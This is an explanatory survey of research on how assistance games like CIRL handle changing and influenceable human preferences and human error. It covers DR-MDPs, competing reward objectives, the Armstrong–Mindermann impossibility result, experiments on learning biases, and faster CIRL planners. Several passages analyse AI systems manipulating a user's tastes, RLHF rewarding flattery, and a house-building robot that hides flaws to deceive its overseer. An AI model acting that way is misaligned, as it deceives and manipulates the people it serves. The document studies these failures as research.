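Psychologists have long suspected that choosing something makes people like it more. In the standard test, the free-choice paradigm, participants rate a set of items, choose between two they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. Typically, the chosen item's rating rises and the rejected item's falls. *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* (Izuma and Murayama, 2013) describes 50 years of such results and a serious objection to them raised by Chen and Risen.

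The objection is that ratings are noisy. Suppose a woman's fixed liking for two prints is 6 and 4, but she happens to rate both 5. She will probably choose the one she likes at 6, and her second ratings will probably be closer to 6 and 4. Her ratings have moved apart even though her preferences, θ in CIRL's terms, stayed the same, because the first ratings measured them badly. Chen and Risen concluded that the evidence for the effect was insufficient, and Izuma and Murayama complained that researchers kept publishing studies with the same flaw.

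Thirteen years later, *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) still treats the effect as real but reports that it occurs mostly when the initial preference is weak or uncertain. This narrower claim is easier to believe. Someone who has bought the same coffee for ten years probably has a stable θ for coffee, while someone choosing her first flat may form much of her preference while choosing.

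People may also infer their preferences from their own behavior. *How decisions and the desire for coherency shape subjective preferences over time* describes a taste test in which experimenters secretly switched the jam that participants had chosen, then asked them to explain their choice. Participants explained choices they had not made. If people infer their preferences this way, they are running something like IRL on themselves, and a robot that acts on a person's behalf supplies some of the data.

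AI systems can affect people more directly. Kanwal and Tran cite an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users in which changing the posts they saw shifted the emotions they expressed. Expressed emotion can affect how someone judges what a machine does for her, though it is not the same as preference.

### A model in which the robot can change θ

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, built a model for this situation called a dynamic reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP. It is a tuple M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩, with these parts:

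- S, the states of the world, and A, the actions open to the AI system.
- Θ, the person's possible "cognitive states", which include anything that affects her evaluations, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probabilities of the next state of the world and the next θ, given the current ones and the AI's action.
- R_θ(s, a, s′), the reward for a step as a person with cognitive state θ would judge it.

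In a dynamic reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP), any value of the reward parameter θ can be used to evaluate any step, including steps taken while the person had a different θ. Carroll and colleagues call a DR-MDP normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best under every θ the person could come to have.

The model assumes that the robot knows the person's θ at every moment and how each action would change it. Carroll and colleagues argue that this assumption strengthens their results, since the difficulties they find can't be due to the robot's ignorance.

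In the main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. At first he values being left alone at 10 a round and being shown a conspiracy theory at −100. After one exposure he becomes a believer and values the next one at 100. Most people would say that the AI should leave him alone. The same numbers also fit a second case, in which Diana is tired and doesn't want an AI trainer to nudge her into exercise. Once she is energised, she wants the nudges, even for times when she will be tired. Many people would side with the later Diana, or at least hesitate. The two cases are mathematically identical, so a rule based only on rewards and transitions must treat them alike.

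### Eight ways to choose whose standard counts

In a milder example, a music assistant can either keep playing what a listener likes now, which she values at 5 a round, or play something new, which she values at 2. One round of the new music permanently changes her taste, and she then values the new music at 8 a round and her old music at 3.

By her present standard, leaving her taste alone scores 50 over ten rounds and shifting it scores 20. By her new standard, leaving it alone scores 30 and shifting it scores 80. The robot knows all these numbers, but they don't determine what it should do, because the two standards favor different actions.

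Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, each with a different rule for handling changing preferences. The table applies them to the listener over ten rounds, assuming her taste would not change without the new music.

| Objective | Standard that counts | Leave | Shift | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Hers at each moment | 50 | 74 | Shift |
| Final reward | Hers at the end | 50 | 80 | Shift |
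| Initial reward | Hers at the start | 50 | 20 | Leave |
| Natural shifts reward | The ones she would have had without the robot's influence | 50 | 20 | Leave |
| Constrained real-time reward | Hers at each moment, but the robot may not alter how her taste develops | 50 | Not allowed | Leave |
| Myopic reward | Hers now, for this round only | 5 | 2 | Leave |
| Privileged reward | One that the designer picks | 50 or 30 | 20 or 80 | Depends on the pick |
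| ParetoUD | Every one she could come to have | Allowed | Not allowed | Leave |

Real-time reward makes influence more attractive the longer the interaction lasts, though it may seem the natural choice because she is the one living through each moment. Shifting her taste lowers the total reward by 3 in the first round and raises it by 3 in every later one, so it breaks even after two rounds and comes out ahead from the third. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for two cognitive states and a one-way change between them. If the average reward after the change is higher than the best available without it, the robot will have an incentive to cause the change once its planning horizon is long enough. They think recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning come closest to this objective, because the reward is usually engagement at the time.

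The objective also assumes that 8 on her new scale means the same as 8 on her old one. A defender could reply that if she really objected to the change, she would rate the first round far lower than 2. If she rated it −23, leaving her alone would win by 50 to 49. But by the same reasoning, her later self could rate the new music at 9, and shifting her preferences would win again by 58 to 50. Carroll and colleagues compare this escalation to strategic voting and point out that it has no natural end.

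Final reward does nothing to discourage influence, because it ignores the person's judgment before the change. Even in a single round, shifting the listener's taste scores higher than leaving it alone, by 8 to 5. Carroll and colleagues think this resembles reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of training chatbots on people's ratings, because people rate an answer after reading it. Flattery can then earn a better rating if it wins over the rater.

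Optimizing the initial reward protects the listener here only because the robot arrived before her taste changed. Had it arrived afterwards, it would have held her to the new taste and resisted any drift back, which Carroll and colleagues call lock-in. This objective can also lead someone to abandon the preferences the robot is serving. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, but who would hate the life once he had it. A robot serving his original ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though each round is worth −10 by his later standard.

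Another example, a version of the video game *Overcooked*, is closer to CIRL because the human acts too. A finished dish scores 25 points and takes three onions and one plate. The human also enjoys the work, gaining θ for each onion she delivers and 1 − θ for each plate. Her preferences shift toward whatever she delivers. Each onion moves θ halfway to 1, and each plate moves it halfway to 0. A dish is worth up to 26 to someone who likes only plates and up to 28 to someone who likes only onions. Under real-time reward, the robot therefore has a reason to block the plates until a plate-lover switches to onions. Under initial reward, it has a reason to keep her from ever delivering an onion, even when delivering one would raise the score.

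The more cautious objectives have other drawbacks. Neither natural shifts reward nor its constrained variant allows the robot to help someone develop beyond what she would have managed without it, which is the purpose of a tutor or a therapy chatbot. A robot optimizing natural shifts reward would still push Parfit's man into poetry, and in most of the examples the constrained objective permits only inaction. A myopic robot will serve clickbait, because the user enjoys it now and loses trust in the system only later. Privileged reward covers proposals to satisfy the preferences a person would have if she were better informed, but somebody has to decide which preferences those are.

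Carroll and colleagues' own proposal is ParetoUD (Pareto efficiency and unambiguous desirability). The robot may follow only policies that score at least as high as inaction under every possible θ, and among those it picks one whose score can't be raised under one θ without lowering it under another. This protects the listener from a change she would now reject. It also stops the robot from introducing her to anything that any possible version of her would rate below inaction. For Bob and Diana, ParetoUD permits only inaction.

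These examples are small and invented, so they show that each objective can fail but not how often it would fail with real people. Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers must either accept a robot that often does nothing or make debatable judgments about which influence is acceptable.

Kanwal and Tran choose to make the judgments. They consider influence unavoidable and often good, so they would have the system maximise its estimate of a person's true well-being within limits on how it may change her. One limit caps the conflict between her short-term wants and her deeper values. Another requires her to endorse the whole course of events afterwards. But they measure endorsement by her final preferences, so the listener, who now rates the new music at 8, would endorse the change, as would Bob. Stopping bad influence then depends on their limit on manipulation, and someone still has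 to decide how strict that limit should be.

### Making θ large enough to include the change

A defender of CIRL can reply that θ described too little. If θ included how a person's tastes develop and how much weight their tastes at each stage should get, it would never need to change.

This is formally correct. Carroll and colleagues prove that for any rule U that scores a whole history of states, actions and cognitive states, an ordinary decision problem with one fixed reward function has the same optimal policies as the DR-MDP scored by U. They put the full history into the state and give no reward until the last step, when the reward is U's score for that history. Adding only the listener's current taste to the state is not enough, because the designer must still say which taste to use to score each step. The obvious choice is the listener's taste at that step, which gives real-time reward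 again.

For the listener, the larger θ needs at least one new number, a weight w between 0 and 1 for her new standard, with 1 − w for her present one. Each round is then worth

- 5(1 − w) + 3w = 5 − 2w if the robot leaves her taste alone,
- 2(1 − w) + 8w = 2 + 6w if it shifts it.

Shifting is better whenever w is above 3/8. The robot can start out uncertain about w and learn it from what she does, as in any CIRL game. The formal objection no longer applies, but CIRL also requires the human to know θ, which now includes w and a description of how her taste would respond to music she has never heard.

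She could find out how her taste responds by trying the music, but in this example trying it changes her taste. In the assistive bandit, a bad lunch might mislead her about what she liked without changing what she liked. The weight w is even harder for her to determine, because more experience doesn't obviously help. She may well set it near 0 before the change and near 1 afterwards, and she has no neutral moment at which to choose it.

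The reply is stronger than this suggests, because knowing θ in CIRL doesn't require being able to state it. People act on views about their future tastes. They delete an app they expect to get hooked on, or take a course to learn to enjoy opera, and a robot could learn something about w from either action. A larger θ seems a reasonable model when someone has a settled view of how she wants to change.

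It works less well when she changes her mind about that too. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Alice asks her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food, and later asks it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. It is hard to find one w that makes both requests sensible. A robot that assumes a fixed θ would probably have to treat one of them as a mistake, but the larger θ was supposed to determine which one. Carroll and colleagues doubt that a single correct U exists for each person. Even if it does, they argue, finding it would require either a complete model of human bias or feedback from a person in an ideal state of mind that nobody can reach.

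### Whether preferences should be the target

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that the problem comes from treating preferences as basic. A preference is only a ranking of options, which people construct from their values and reasons. The listener could rank the records the same way whether she likes quiet music because it helps her concentrate or because her sister plays it. In the first case she may welcome any new music that helps her concentrate, but in the second she may not.

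They also argue that some options cannot be ranked. Someone choosing between poverty in a democracy and comfort in a country without political freedom may prefer neither to the other and still not regard them as equal. CIRL's reward function cannot represent this because it gives every outcome a number.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider reward learning adequate for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are usually willing to trade one value against another. For an assistant that helps someone across many parts of her life over a long time, they propose a different target, the ideal of a good assistant. This assistant stays uncertain about what she wants, leaves hard choices to her and lets her values change without manipulating her. It still has to learn her preferences, so it could use something like CIRL's inference.

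Such an assistant could tell the listener about the new music and let her decide, but it would not slip the music into her queue to change her. That seems right, but it depends on distinguishing acceptable influence from manipulation, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues admit that it isn't obvious how to do so. They want everyone with a stake in these systems to negotiate the standards.

Later work has mostly accepted the criticism and argued about what should replace preferences. The 2026 review *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* examined 94 alignment papers and found that most did not define values and used preferences in their place. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) proposes "thick" models of value, which include the reasons and social meaning that a preference ranking leaves out. Kanwal and Tran object that the proposal describes what such a system should look like but gives no mechanism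 for training or controlling one.

*Position* (2026) proposes aligning AI with people's aspirations, such as wanting a machine to be accurate even when flattery would please them more. This would help with the sycophantic chatbot. But it resembles the privileged reward objective, because designers must decide which wishes count as aspirations. A person's aspirations can also change.

*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) offers a more useful test. It distinguishes satisfying a preference that an AI system has induced from flourishing, which it associates with commitments that are informed, endorsed on reflection and open to revision. This test could separate Diana from Bob, whose new beliefs are presumably false. It could also count against the listener's change, because she can't reverse it. Applying the test requires facts that the rewards don't contain, since the numbers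 for Bob and Diana are identical.

*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) takes the most radical position. It treats preferences as products of social learning and self-interpretation, and denies that they cause behaviour. If that is right, there is no θ causing the human's actions for the robot to discover, though a fixed θ might still summarise those actions well enough over a few hours.

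Carroll and colleagues note that a reward function that can depend on the whole history can encode any behaviour a designer wants, including that of a good assistant. One could therefore defend the idea of preferences as flexible enough to account for changes during the interaction. But a CIRL robot learns its reward function from one person's actions, and she may know no better than the robot what a good assistant would do.

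## Three counterexamples in which human error is read as preference

A person can have settled preferences, know what they are, and still act badly on them. She may be missing a relevant fact, or she may be unable to work out what would get her what she wants. CIRL does not account for such mistakes, because the robot interprets everything she does as part of an optimal policy.

In 2016 Hadfield-Menell gave a talk on CIRL in a colloquium series run by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI alignment (MIRI 2016). He used a toy example to show that a robot that is unsure what people want has a reason to let them switch it off. The argument still worked if the human made random mistakes or was slightly biased. Participants in the workshops that followed came up with three examples of human error that would break the model.

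In each example, the robot has a correct model of the world, including what the human will do, and its prior assigns the best reward function nonzero probability. It still goes wrong because it infers θ as though the human were following the optimal policy, even when it can predict that she won't.

### Circular preferences

A robot can offer a woman two or three of the options A, B and C. Given two, she takes A over B, B over C, and C over A. Given all three, she takes A one time in six, B two times in six and C three times in six. Offering all three costs 1. The robot thinks two hypotheses equally likely:

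- B is worth 10, C is worth 5 and A is worth nothing.
- C is worth 10, B is worth 5 and A is worth nothing.

If she chooses optimally, offering B and C brings 10 under either hypothesis. Offering all three brings 9, and offering A with one of the others brings 7.5 on average. The robot therefore offers B and C, she takes B, and it concludes that the first hypothesis is true.

If the robot had kept offering all three options and allowed for random slips, it would have settled on the second hypothesis, because she takes C more often than B. Neither hypothesis describes her, since both rank A last and she would choose A over B. But a robot that is sure of the first hypothesis has nothing to gain by showing her A again.

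The harm is that the robot becomes certain after asking a question whose answer happened to fit a fixed reward function. The workshop participants wanted it to stay uncertain and keep looking for other evidence of what she wants. No reward is lost in any obvious sense, because there is no true θ to measure the loss against.

### A puzzle she can't solve alone

In the second example, a human wants to solve a hard mathematical puzzle but needs a hint. The robot could solve the puzzle outright, and it knows that she will give up without help.

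Suppose solving a puzzle is worth 10 to someone if she wants to solve it and nothing if she doesn't, and a hint subtracts 1 either way. A CIRL robot assumes that if she wants the solution, she will find it herself, so a hint would only lower the value from 10 to 9. If she doesn't want it, a hint would lower the value from 0 to −1. The robot therefore gives no hint in either case. When she gives up, it becomes confident that she never wanted to solve the puzzle.

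A robot that took her limits into account would learn nothing from her giving up. If it assigned probability p to her wanting the solution, it would value a hint at 10p − 1, so it would help whenever p was above 10 percent.

A defender of CIRL could write the human's limit into the game by leaving "enter the solution" off her list of actions until she has had a hint. This is reasonable for something she physically can't do, such as lifting a piano. It is less convincing for the puzzle, because she can press every key the solution requires and just doesn't know which ones to press. To model that as a missing action, a designer has to know in advance what she can work out for herself.

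### A builder who can hide flaws

In the third example, a robot builds houses. When it builds honestly, the house is flawless 80 percent of the time, and the human can see any flaws. It can also build deceptively, which always hides any flaws. The human then either approves the house or has it torn down. An honest house is worth 10 if she approves it, and any house she rejects is worth 0. The robot is unsure only about the value of a deceptive house that she approves, which is −100 if she hates deception and 11 if she loves it.

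Honest building yields 0.8 × 10 = 8 per round. To estimate the value of deception, the robot assumes that the human plays optimally. A human who hates deception would then reject the house and get 0, while one who loves it would approve and get 11. If the two are equally likely, hiding flaws has an expected value of 5.5 in the first round.

That is less than 8, but her verdict would reveal which kind of human she is. The robot could then build deceptively for 11 or honestly for 8, an average of 9.5. Over n rounds, testing her first yields 5.5 + 9.5(n − 1), compared with 8n for always building honestly, so deception gives a higher total once there are at least three rounds.

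The real human can't see the flaws, so she approves the deceptive house even if she hates deception. The robot concludes that she loves deception and builds deceptively in every later round.

| Rounds | Honest throughout | Deceive first: what the robot expects | Deceive first: what a human who hates deception gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 5.5 | −100 |
| 2 | 16 | 15 | −200 |
| 3 | 24 | 24.5 | −300 |
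| 10 | 80 | 91 | −1,000 |

The robot is running an experiment, not deceiving her to win approval. The experiment would be informative if she could see what the robot had done, but the robot's calculation gives no weight to the possibility that she can't.

Allowing for random slips doesn't help. Suppose the robot uses a Boltzmann-rational model of a human so careless that she approves an honest house worth 10 only 62 percent of the time. One approval of a deceptive house still raises the robot's probability that she loves deception from 50 to 99 percent, because in that model a slip that loses 100 is extremely rare. In fact, she makes this error often, and always in the same direction. *Learning (meta-)preferences* points out that procrastination is another error that does not fit the formula of true preferences plus noise.

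The examples describe a robot that predicts her approval with one model and interprets it with another, which no sensible robot would do. A Bayesian robot with a single correct model would know that she approves deceptive houses either way, so it would learn nothing from her approval. But a robot with a single wrong model, in which she always plays optimally, builds exactly the same houses as the robot in the examples. Her approval isn't unlikely under that model, which gave it a 50 percent chance.

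### Ignorance, inability and inconsistency

Unlike the human in the assistive bandit, the humans in these three examples know their reward functions, but something different goes wrong in each example.

| Case | What is wrong | CIRL condition that fails | What the robot wrongly concludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circular choices | Inconsistency: no single ranking fits what she chooses | There is a θ for her to know | She likes B best |
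| Puzzle | Inability: she knows what she wants but can't find the actions that achieve it | She plays the optimal policy | She doesn't want the solution |
| Builder | Ignorance of facts: she doesn't know that the house may have hidden flaws | Both players see the state of the world | She loves being deceived |

In the puzzle and builder examples, the human knows θ, so CIRL's first assumption holds. The second fails because the robot has the wrong model of how she acts on θ. Circular choices violate the first assumption in a more basic way than a learner's choices do. A learner can find out what she likes by trying things, but more experience won't produce a consistent ranking from circular preferences.

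This distinction answers a commenter on the post *Biased reward-learning in CIRL* who thought such failings fairly minor. The commenter asked how anyone could expect an AI to figure out what a person wants if she is irrational or can't figure it out herself. That question is reasonable for circular choices, but in the other two cases she could explain exactly what she wants, and a friend would easily understand her.

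The natural reply to all three examples is to give the robot a realistic model of the human. This works very well for the builder. If the robot knows that the human will approve any deceptive house, it values deception at (11 − 100)/2 = −44.5 and builds honestly. It would build a deceptive house only if it were more than 97 percent sure that she loves deception.

When the human's choices are circular, a realistic model predicts what she will pick from every menu but doesn't determine which menu the robot should offer. Someone has to decide whether her choices from pairs count for more than her choices from all three options, because her choices alone can't settle it.

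### Why behaviour can't separate wants from mistakes

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that a realistic model of the human can't be inferred from behaviour alone. It describes a person by a reward function R and a planner p, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all her skill, ignorance and bias. Her policy is π = p(R), and an observer sees only π.

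Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function R, some planner p gives p(R) = π. They prove it with the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives.

The house buyer shows what this means. She approves sound honest houses, rejects flawed ones and approves every deceptive house. Here are five explanations:

| What she wants | How well she pursues it |
|---|---|
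| Sound houses and no deception | Well, except that she can't see hidden flaws |
| Sound houses, and deception too | Perfectly |
| Nothing | She follows a fixed habit |
| To do exactly what she does in each situation | Perfectly |
| To avoid doing what she does in each situation | As badly as possible |

All five predict the same verdict on every house, so watching her judge another thousand houses would not rule any of them out. This is worse than the familiar ambiguities in IRL. Doubling every reward changes neither her behaviour nor her ranking of outcomes, so the robot loses nothing by not knowing the scale. Other ambiguities disappear when an observer can watch an optimal person in enough different environments, but more environments would not help here, because the observer already knows what she would do in all of them.

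Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever policy the robot follows, some reward function compatible with the human's behaviour gives that policy at least half the worst possible regret.

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward function. Any explanation of the buyer must contain enough information to reproduce her policy. The explanations in the last three rows of the table add only a few lines of code to that, so they are close to the simplest available. The sensible explanation in the first row also has to specify which flaws she can spot, how far deception misleads her and what she values.

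The claim that sensible explanations are more complex is a conjecture, and the evidence for it is indirect. People in different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, and individuals change their minds about what is rational when they hear an argument. But favouring simple explanations would fail even if the conjecture were false. If we reverse every reward in an explanation and replace the planner with one that pursues the opposite of whatever reward it is given, the two reversals cancel out. The behaviour is unchanged, and the program is barely longer. A robot therefore can't use a preference for short programs to tell whether someone wants a thing or wants to avoid it.

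Armstrong and Mindermann give a poker example of such a reversal. Alice has a full house and can call or fold. Bob wins only if he holds the two remaining tens, which is unlikely, but he has been betting with great confidence, and Alice calls. She may want his money and think she has the better hand because the cards favour her. Or she may be in love with him, want to flatter him by letting him win, and think he has the better hand because he seems so confident. Both explanations fit the call, but their reward functions are exact opposites.

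Most people would find out by watching Alice when she knows Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that this would work in practice, but point out that anyone who reads people this way already makes many assumptions about what counts as reasonable behaviour, which they call normative assumptions. Looking inside Alice's head could also help if it showed whether she was estimating her odds from the cards or from Bob's manner, but an observer would have to know what each part of her thinking represents.

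*Biased reward-learning in CIRL* applies the theorem to a robot that can manipulate the human with a trick, propaganda or a drug. She pursues θ₁ if manipulated and θ₀ otherwise. The robot can predict this switch and still interpret it in two ways. It can treat θ₀ as what she wants and the rest as error, though nothing in her behaviour favours that reading. Or it can treat her as fully rational, with one complicated preference, "θ₁ if manipulated and θ₀ if not". On that second reading, the robot may as well manipulate her whenever θ₁ is easier to satisfy.

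A robot that knew the human's true reward function could still be harmful. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest defining manipulation as putting a person in a situation where her own policy serves her badly. By that definition, failing to make her perfectly rational also counts as manipulation, because there is no natural baseline. A robot that knows both what she wants and how poorly she pursues it can often do better by taking the decision away from her.

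Inferring preferences may still be possible. People regularly guess each other's wishes, and their guesses often agree, so they must share some assumptions that exclude absurd explanations. The theorem shows that a robot cannot learn those assumptions from behaviour alone.

### Trying to learn the biases

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested how much a robot could learn with only a few such assumptions. Their motivating case is a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. If a robot attributes this to a weakness for short-term pleasures, it may infer that she enjoys writing all night. It could then delete the draft so that she can enjoy writing it again.

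Daniel Filan, interviewing Rohin Shah on AXRP, asked whether learning biases and rewards together wasn't "literally impossible". Shah and colleagues accept the impossibility result and add assumptions to get around it. They suppose that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. They then try two further assumptions separately:

- The robot knows what she wants in some tasks. It learns her planner from those, then uses it to infer the rewards in other tasks.
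- She is close to optimal. The robot starts with a planner trained to imitate an optimal agent, then adjusts planner and rewards together to fit her behaviour.

The simulated people were programs moving around 14 × 14 grids with seven squares that carried rewards or penalties. One program was optimal. The other five had systematic biases: two gave in to nearby temptations or took detours to avoid them, one looked only a few steps ahead, one was overconfident and one was underconfident. Each of the six also had a noisy version that chose by the Boltzmann rule. The robot saw 8,000 demonstrations, inferred rewards and used them to plan. The table shows the percentage of the best possible reward it earned, averaged separately over the six noiseless and six noisy programs.

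| Robot's model of the planner | Without noise | With noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes optimal | 86.6 | 47.4 | 67.0 |
| Assumes Boltzmann-rational | 74.6 | 84.8 | 79.7 |
| Learned from tasks with known rewards | 86.6 | 92.5 | 89.5 |
| Learned, starting from optimal | 87.0 | 85.8 | 86.4 |
| Learned, with no starting point | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Exact planning, assumes near-optimal | 95.8 | 48.1 | 71.9 |

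The robot with no starting point earned almost nothing, much as the theorem suggests. The other two learning methods beat both fixed assumptions on average, but the breakdown is less favorable to the idea of learning biases. Without noise, a robot that assumed the human was optimal did as well as the learners, even though five of the six programs were biased. Most of the learners' advantage over that robot came from coping with noise.

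Learning the bias helped most clearly with the noisy programs that had trouble with temptation. With them, the robot that knew some rewards earned over 98 percent, while one that assumed Boltzmann rationality earned about 76 percent.

The first five rows use a neural network to imitate planning, which introduces errors. With an optimal demonstrator, an exact planner earned 98.1 percent and the first learning method earned 86.9 percent. Shah and colleagues concluded that the loss from approximate planning was much larger than the benefit of learning biases. That holds for the noiseless programs, but exact planning earned under 9 percent with two of the noisy ones. The experiment also involved no real people, and its grids were easy because a robot only had to identify the best square and stay there.

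Known biases can even be useful. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which two rewards lie beyond a dangerous hole. A rational human stays away whatever θ is, so the robot can't learn from her behaviour which reward she prefers. An optimist makes the mistake of taking the risk and heads for the reward she wants, so a robot that knows she is an optimist learns θ from her choice.

### What researchers have found since

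Later work has mostly confirmed the limit in particular settings and looked for extra information to overcome it. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) covers choices between two options, which are commonly used to train chatbots. A person's choice may depend on how much she prefers one option, how much attention she pays and which option she picks by default. If she picks the first option 75 percent of the time, the log odds are 1.1. She may like it better by one unit and have almost no default, or like it worse by one unit and have a default of 2.1 in its favour. More comparisons of the same kind would measure the 75 percent more precisely but would not show which explanation is right.

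Economists met a similar problem in the 1990s. As *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, behaviour depends on what people want, what they believe their actions will lead to and how much they discount the future. When the reward is known, as with a tennis server who presumably wants to win the game, an analyst can infer people's beliefs from their behaviour. This would help a robot detect ignorance of facts, but a CIRL robot does not know the reward and is trying to learn it.

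People who are still learning what to do reveal less about their preferences. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) proves that an observer that knows only that a learner's average regret falls to zero can infer her favourite action in each situation, but nothing general about how she ranks the rest. The stronger assumption that she approaches Boltzmann rationality gives guarantees about the whole reward function, but a perfectly Boltzmann-rational person would have to know the value of every action exactly.

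*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes a more practical change: lowering the assumed rationality wherever a bias is likely to distort someone's judgement. The builder could then give less weight to her approval of deceptive houses. This delays the mistake but doesn't prevent it. If the careless human above is assumed to be ten times less rational when she judges deceptive houses, the robot needs about 15 approvals, instead of one, to become 99 percent sure that she loves deception. It avoids that conclusion indefinitely only if the assumed rationality is zero, which amounts to someone having already told it to ignore her approval of these houses.

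An observer can also intervene. According to *From Observation to Intervention* (2026), a biased user in one environment can behave exactly like an unbiased user in another where the rewards have a different scale. The paper proposes testing for bias by intervening with techniques that attackers developed to corrupt the rewards of learning systems. This can produce evidence that passive observation can't. But the robot builder also intervened when it hid the flaws to see how she would react, and it still drew the wrong conclusion because it was mistaken about how someone who hates deception behaves when she has been deceived.

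## A cooking game and the cost of computing the human's policy

Even if the human knows θ, sees everything that matters and plays her part of the optimal policy pair, the robot must still compute that part before it can interpret her actions. The amount of computation grows very quickly with the number of things she might want. Malik and colleagues measured this growth in their cooking game, in which a human wants a particular meal but can't tell the robot which.

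The running example has three ingredients and two recipes. A sandwich takes two units of bread and one of meat. Tomato soup takes one unit of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes. In each turn, the human and the robot each prepare one unit of an ingredient or do nothing. Both earn 1 if they end up with the meal she wants and 0 otherwise. The recipe she wants is θ, and the robot initially considers both recipes equally likely.

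### What the planner has to search

In the POMDP reduction, the coordinator's choice in each turn is a robot action together with a list of human actions, one for each recipe. With |Aᴴ| human actions, |Aᴿ| robot actions and |Θ| recipes, the number of options is

|Aᴴ|^|Θ| × |Aᴿ|.

With two ingredients, each player has three actions, because doing nothing counts as an action. Four recipes give 3⁴ × 3 = 243 options, and six give 3⁶ × 3 = 2,187. Each extra recipe triples the number of options, even though the players' actions stay the same.

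Those options cover only a single turn. A two-turn plan also needs a second-turn option for each of the human's three possible first actions, so n options per turn give as many as n⁴ plans, which is about 43 million with three recipes and 3.5 billion with four.

### Computing her action instead of searching for it

In a CIRL game, the human's best action depends on what the robot will do next, and the robot's best plan depends on what she does. A planner therefore can't treat her as part of the robot's environment, as it could if she ignored the robot and chose her actions based only on her recipe and the food prepared so far.

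Malik and colleagues found that this circularity is not a problem if the planner works backwards. It starts with the last turn and moves towards the first, so at each turn it already has the robot's possible plans for all the later ones. A plan σ = (aᴿ, v) consists of the robot's action now, aᴿ, and a function v, where v(aᴴ) is the plan the robot will follow after seeing the human do aᴴ. The planner stores a value V(σ, s) for each plan σ and state s, where a state consists of the food prepared so far and θ.

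The standard way to compute these values is the Bellman update, which builds the value of a plan from the values of its continuations. To use it, the planner must know how likely each human action is. The modified update works this out from the robot's own plan:

1. For each human action, compute what it leads to, given the reply the robot has planned: Q(s, aᴴ, σ) = Σ T(s, aᴴ, aᴿ, s′) V(v(aᴴ), s′), where the sum runs over the possible next states s′.
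2. Assume that she takes the action with the highest Q.
3. Set the value of the plan to V(σ, s) = R(s) + γ max Q(s, aᴴ, σ), where the maximum is over her actions.
4. Discard any plan that is not the best one for some belief, and move back a turn.

The two-recipe game is small enough to work through by hand if the pair has two turns. Malik and colleagues give an example plan in which the robot prepares meat first and then responds to what the human prepared. The table adds the robot's reply if she does nothing. It shows the pair's undiscounted reward if she uses her second move well.

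| She prepares | Robot's planned second move | If she wants a sandwich | If she wants soup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Bread | 1 | 0 |
| Bread | Bread | 1 | 0 |
| Meat | Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Tomatoes | Tomatoes | 0 | 1 |

The planner takes the highest number in each column. The human should prepare nothing or bread if she wants a sandwich, and tomatoes if she wants soup, so the robot's plan is worth 1 in both cases. The original reduction would have tested the robot's plan against all 16 possible lists of human actions. With six recipes, it would have tested 4,096 lists, while the table would have 24 entries.

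Each column can be solved separately because the robot's replies are already fixed. What she would do if she wanted soup does not affect what happens when she wants a sandwich, so the best list pairs each recipe with its best action. The recipes still affect one another when the planner compares robot plans, since a single reply to bread has to serve every recipe for which she would prepare bread. Malik and colleagues prove that the update never discards the optimal policy and that it reduces the time and memory needed for each step by a factor of |Aᴴ|^|Θ|.

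(This particular game is easier than it looks. A robot that made meat and then bread, whatever the human did, would also succeed, because both meals contain one unit of each and she could supply the rest. The robot has to learn what she wants only when the recipes have less in common.)

### Times and limits

Malik and colleagues timed both methods on games with two ingredients, using a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory.

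| Recipes | Options per turn in the original reduction | Original method (seconds) | Modified update (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27 | 4.448 | 0.071 |
| 3 | 81 | 394.546 | 0.111 |
| 4 | 243 | Out of memory | 0.158 |
| 5 | 729 | Out of memory | 0.219 |
| 6 | 2,187 | Out of memory | 0.307 |

With three recipes, the modified update is about 3,500 times faster than the original. Going from two recipes to three made the original method 89 times slower, close to the 81-fold increase in the number of two-turn plans. Under the modified update, there are at most 81 two-turn plans however many recipes there are, and the planner only has to store a value for each extra recipe.

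Extra ingredients are a bigger problem for both methods, probably because every plan must include a response to each thing the human might prepare. With three ingredients, the original method did not finish within two hours, while the modified method took five seconds.

For larger games, Malik and colleagues made the same change to two approximate planners, POMCP and PBVI. POMCP simulates random futures instead of comparing every plan. With four ingredients and four recipes, standard POMCP reached an average reward of 0.43 after 30,000 simulations and the modified version reached 0.63, though both results varied a lot between runs. PBVI works with a sample of possible beliefs. Given an hour, the standard version got no reward on a game with five ingredients, while the modified version got the maximum reward with five, six and seven ingredients. One of the games they solved had about ten billion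 states.

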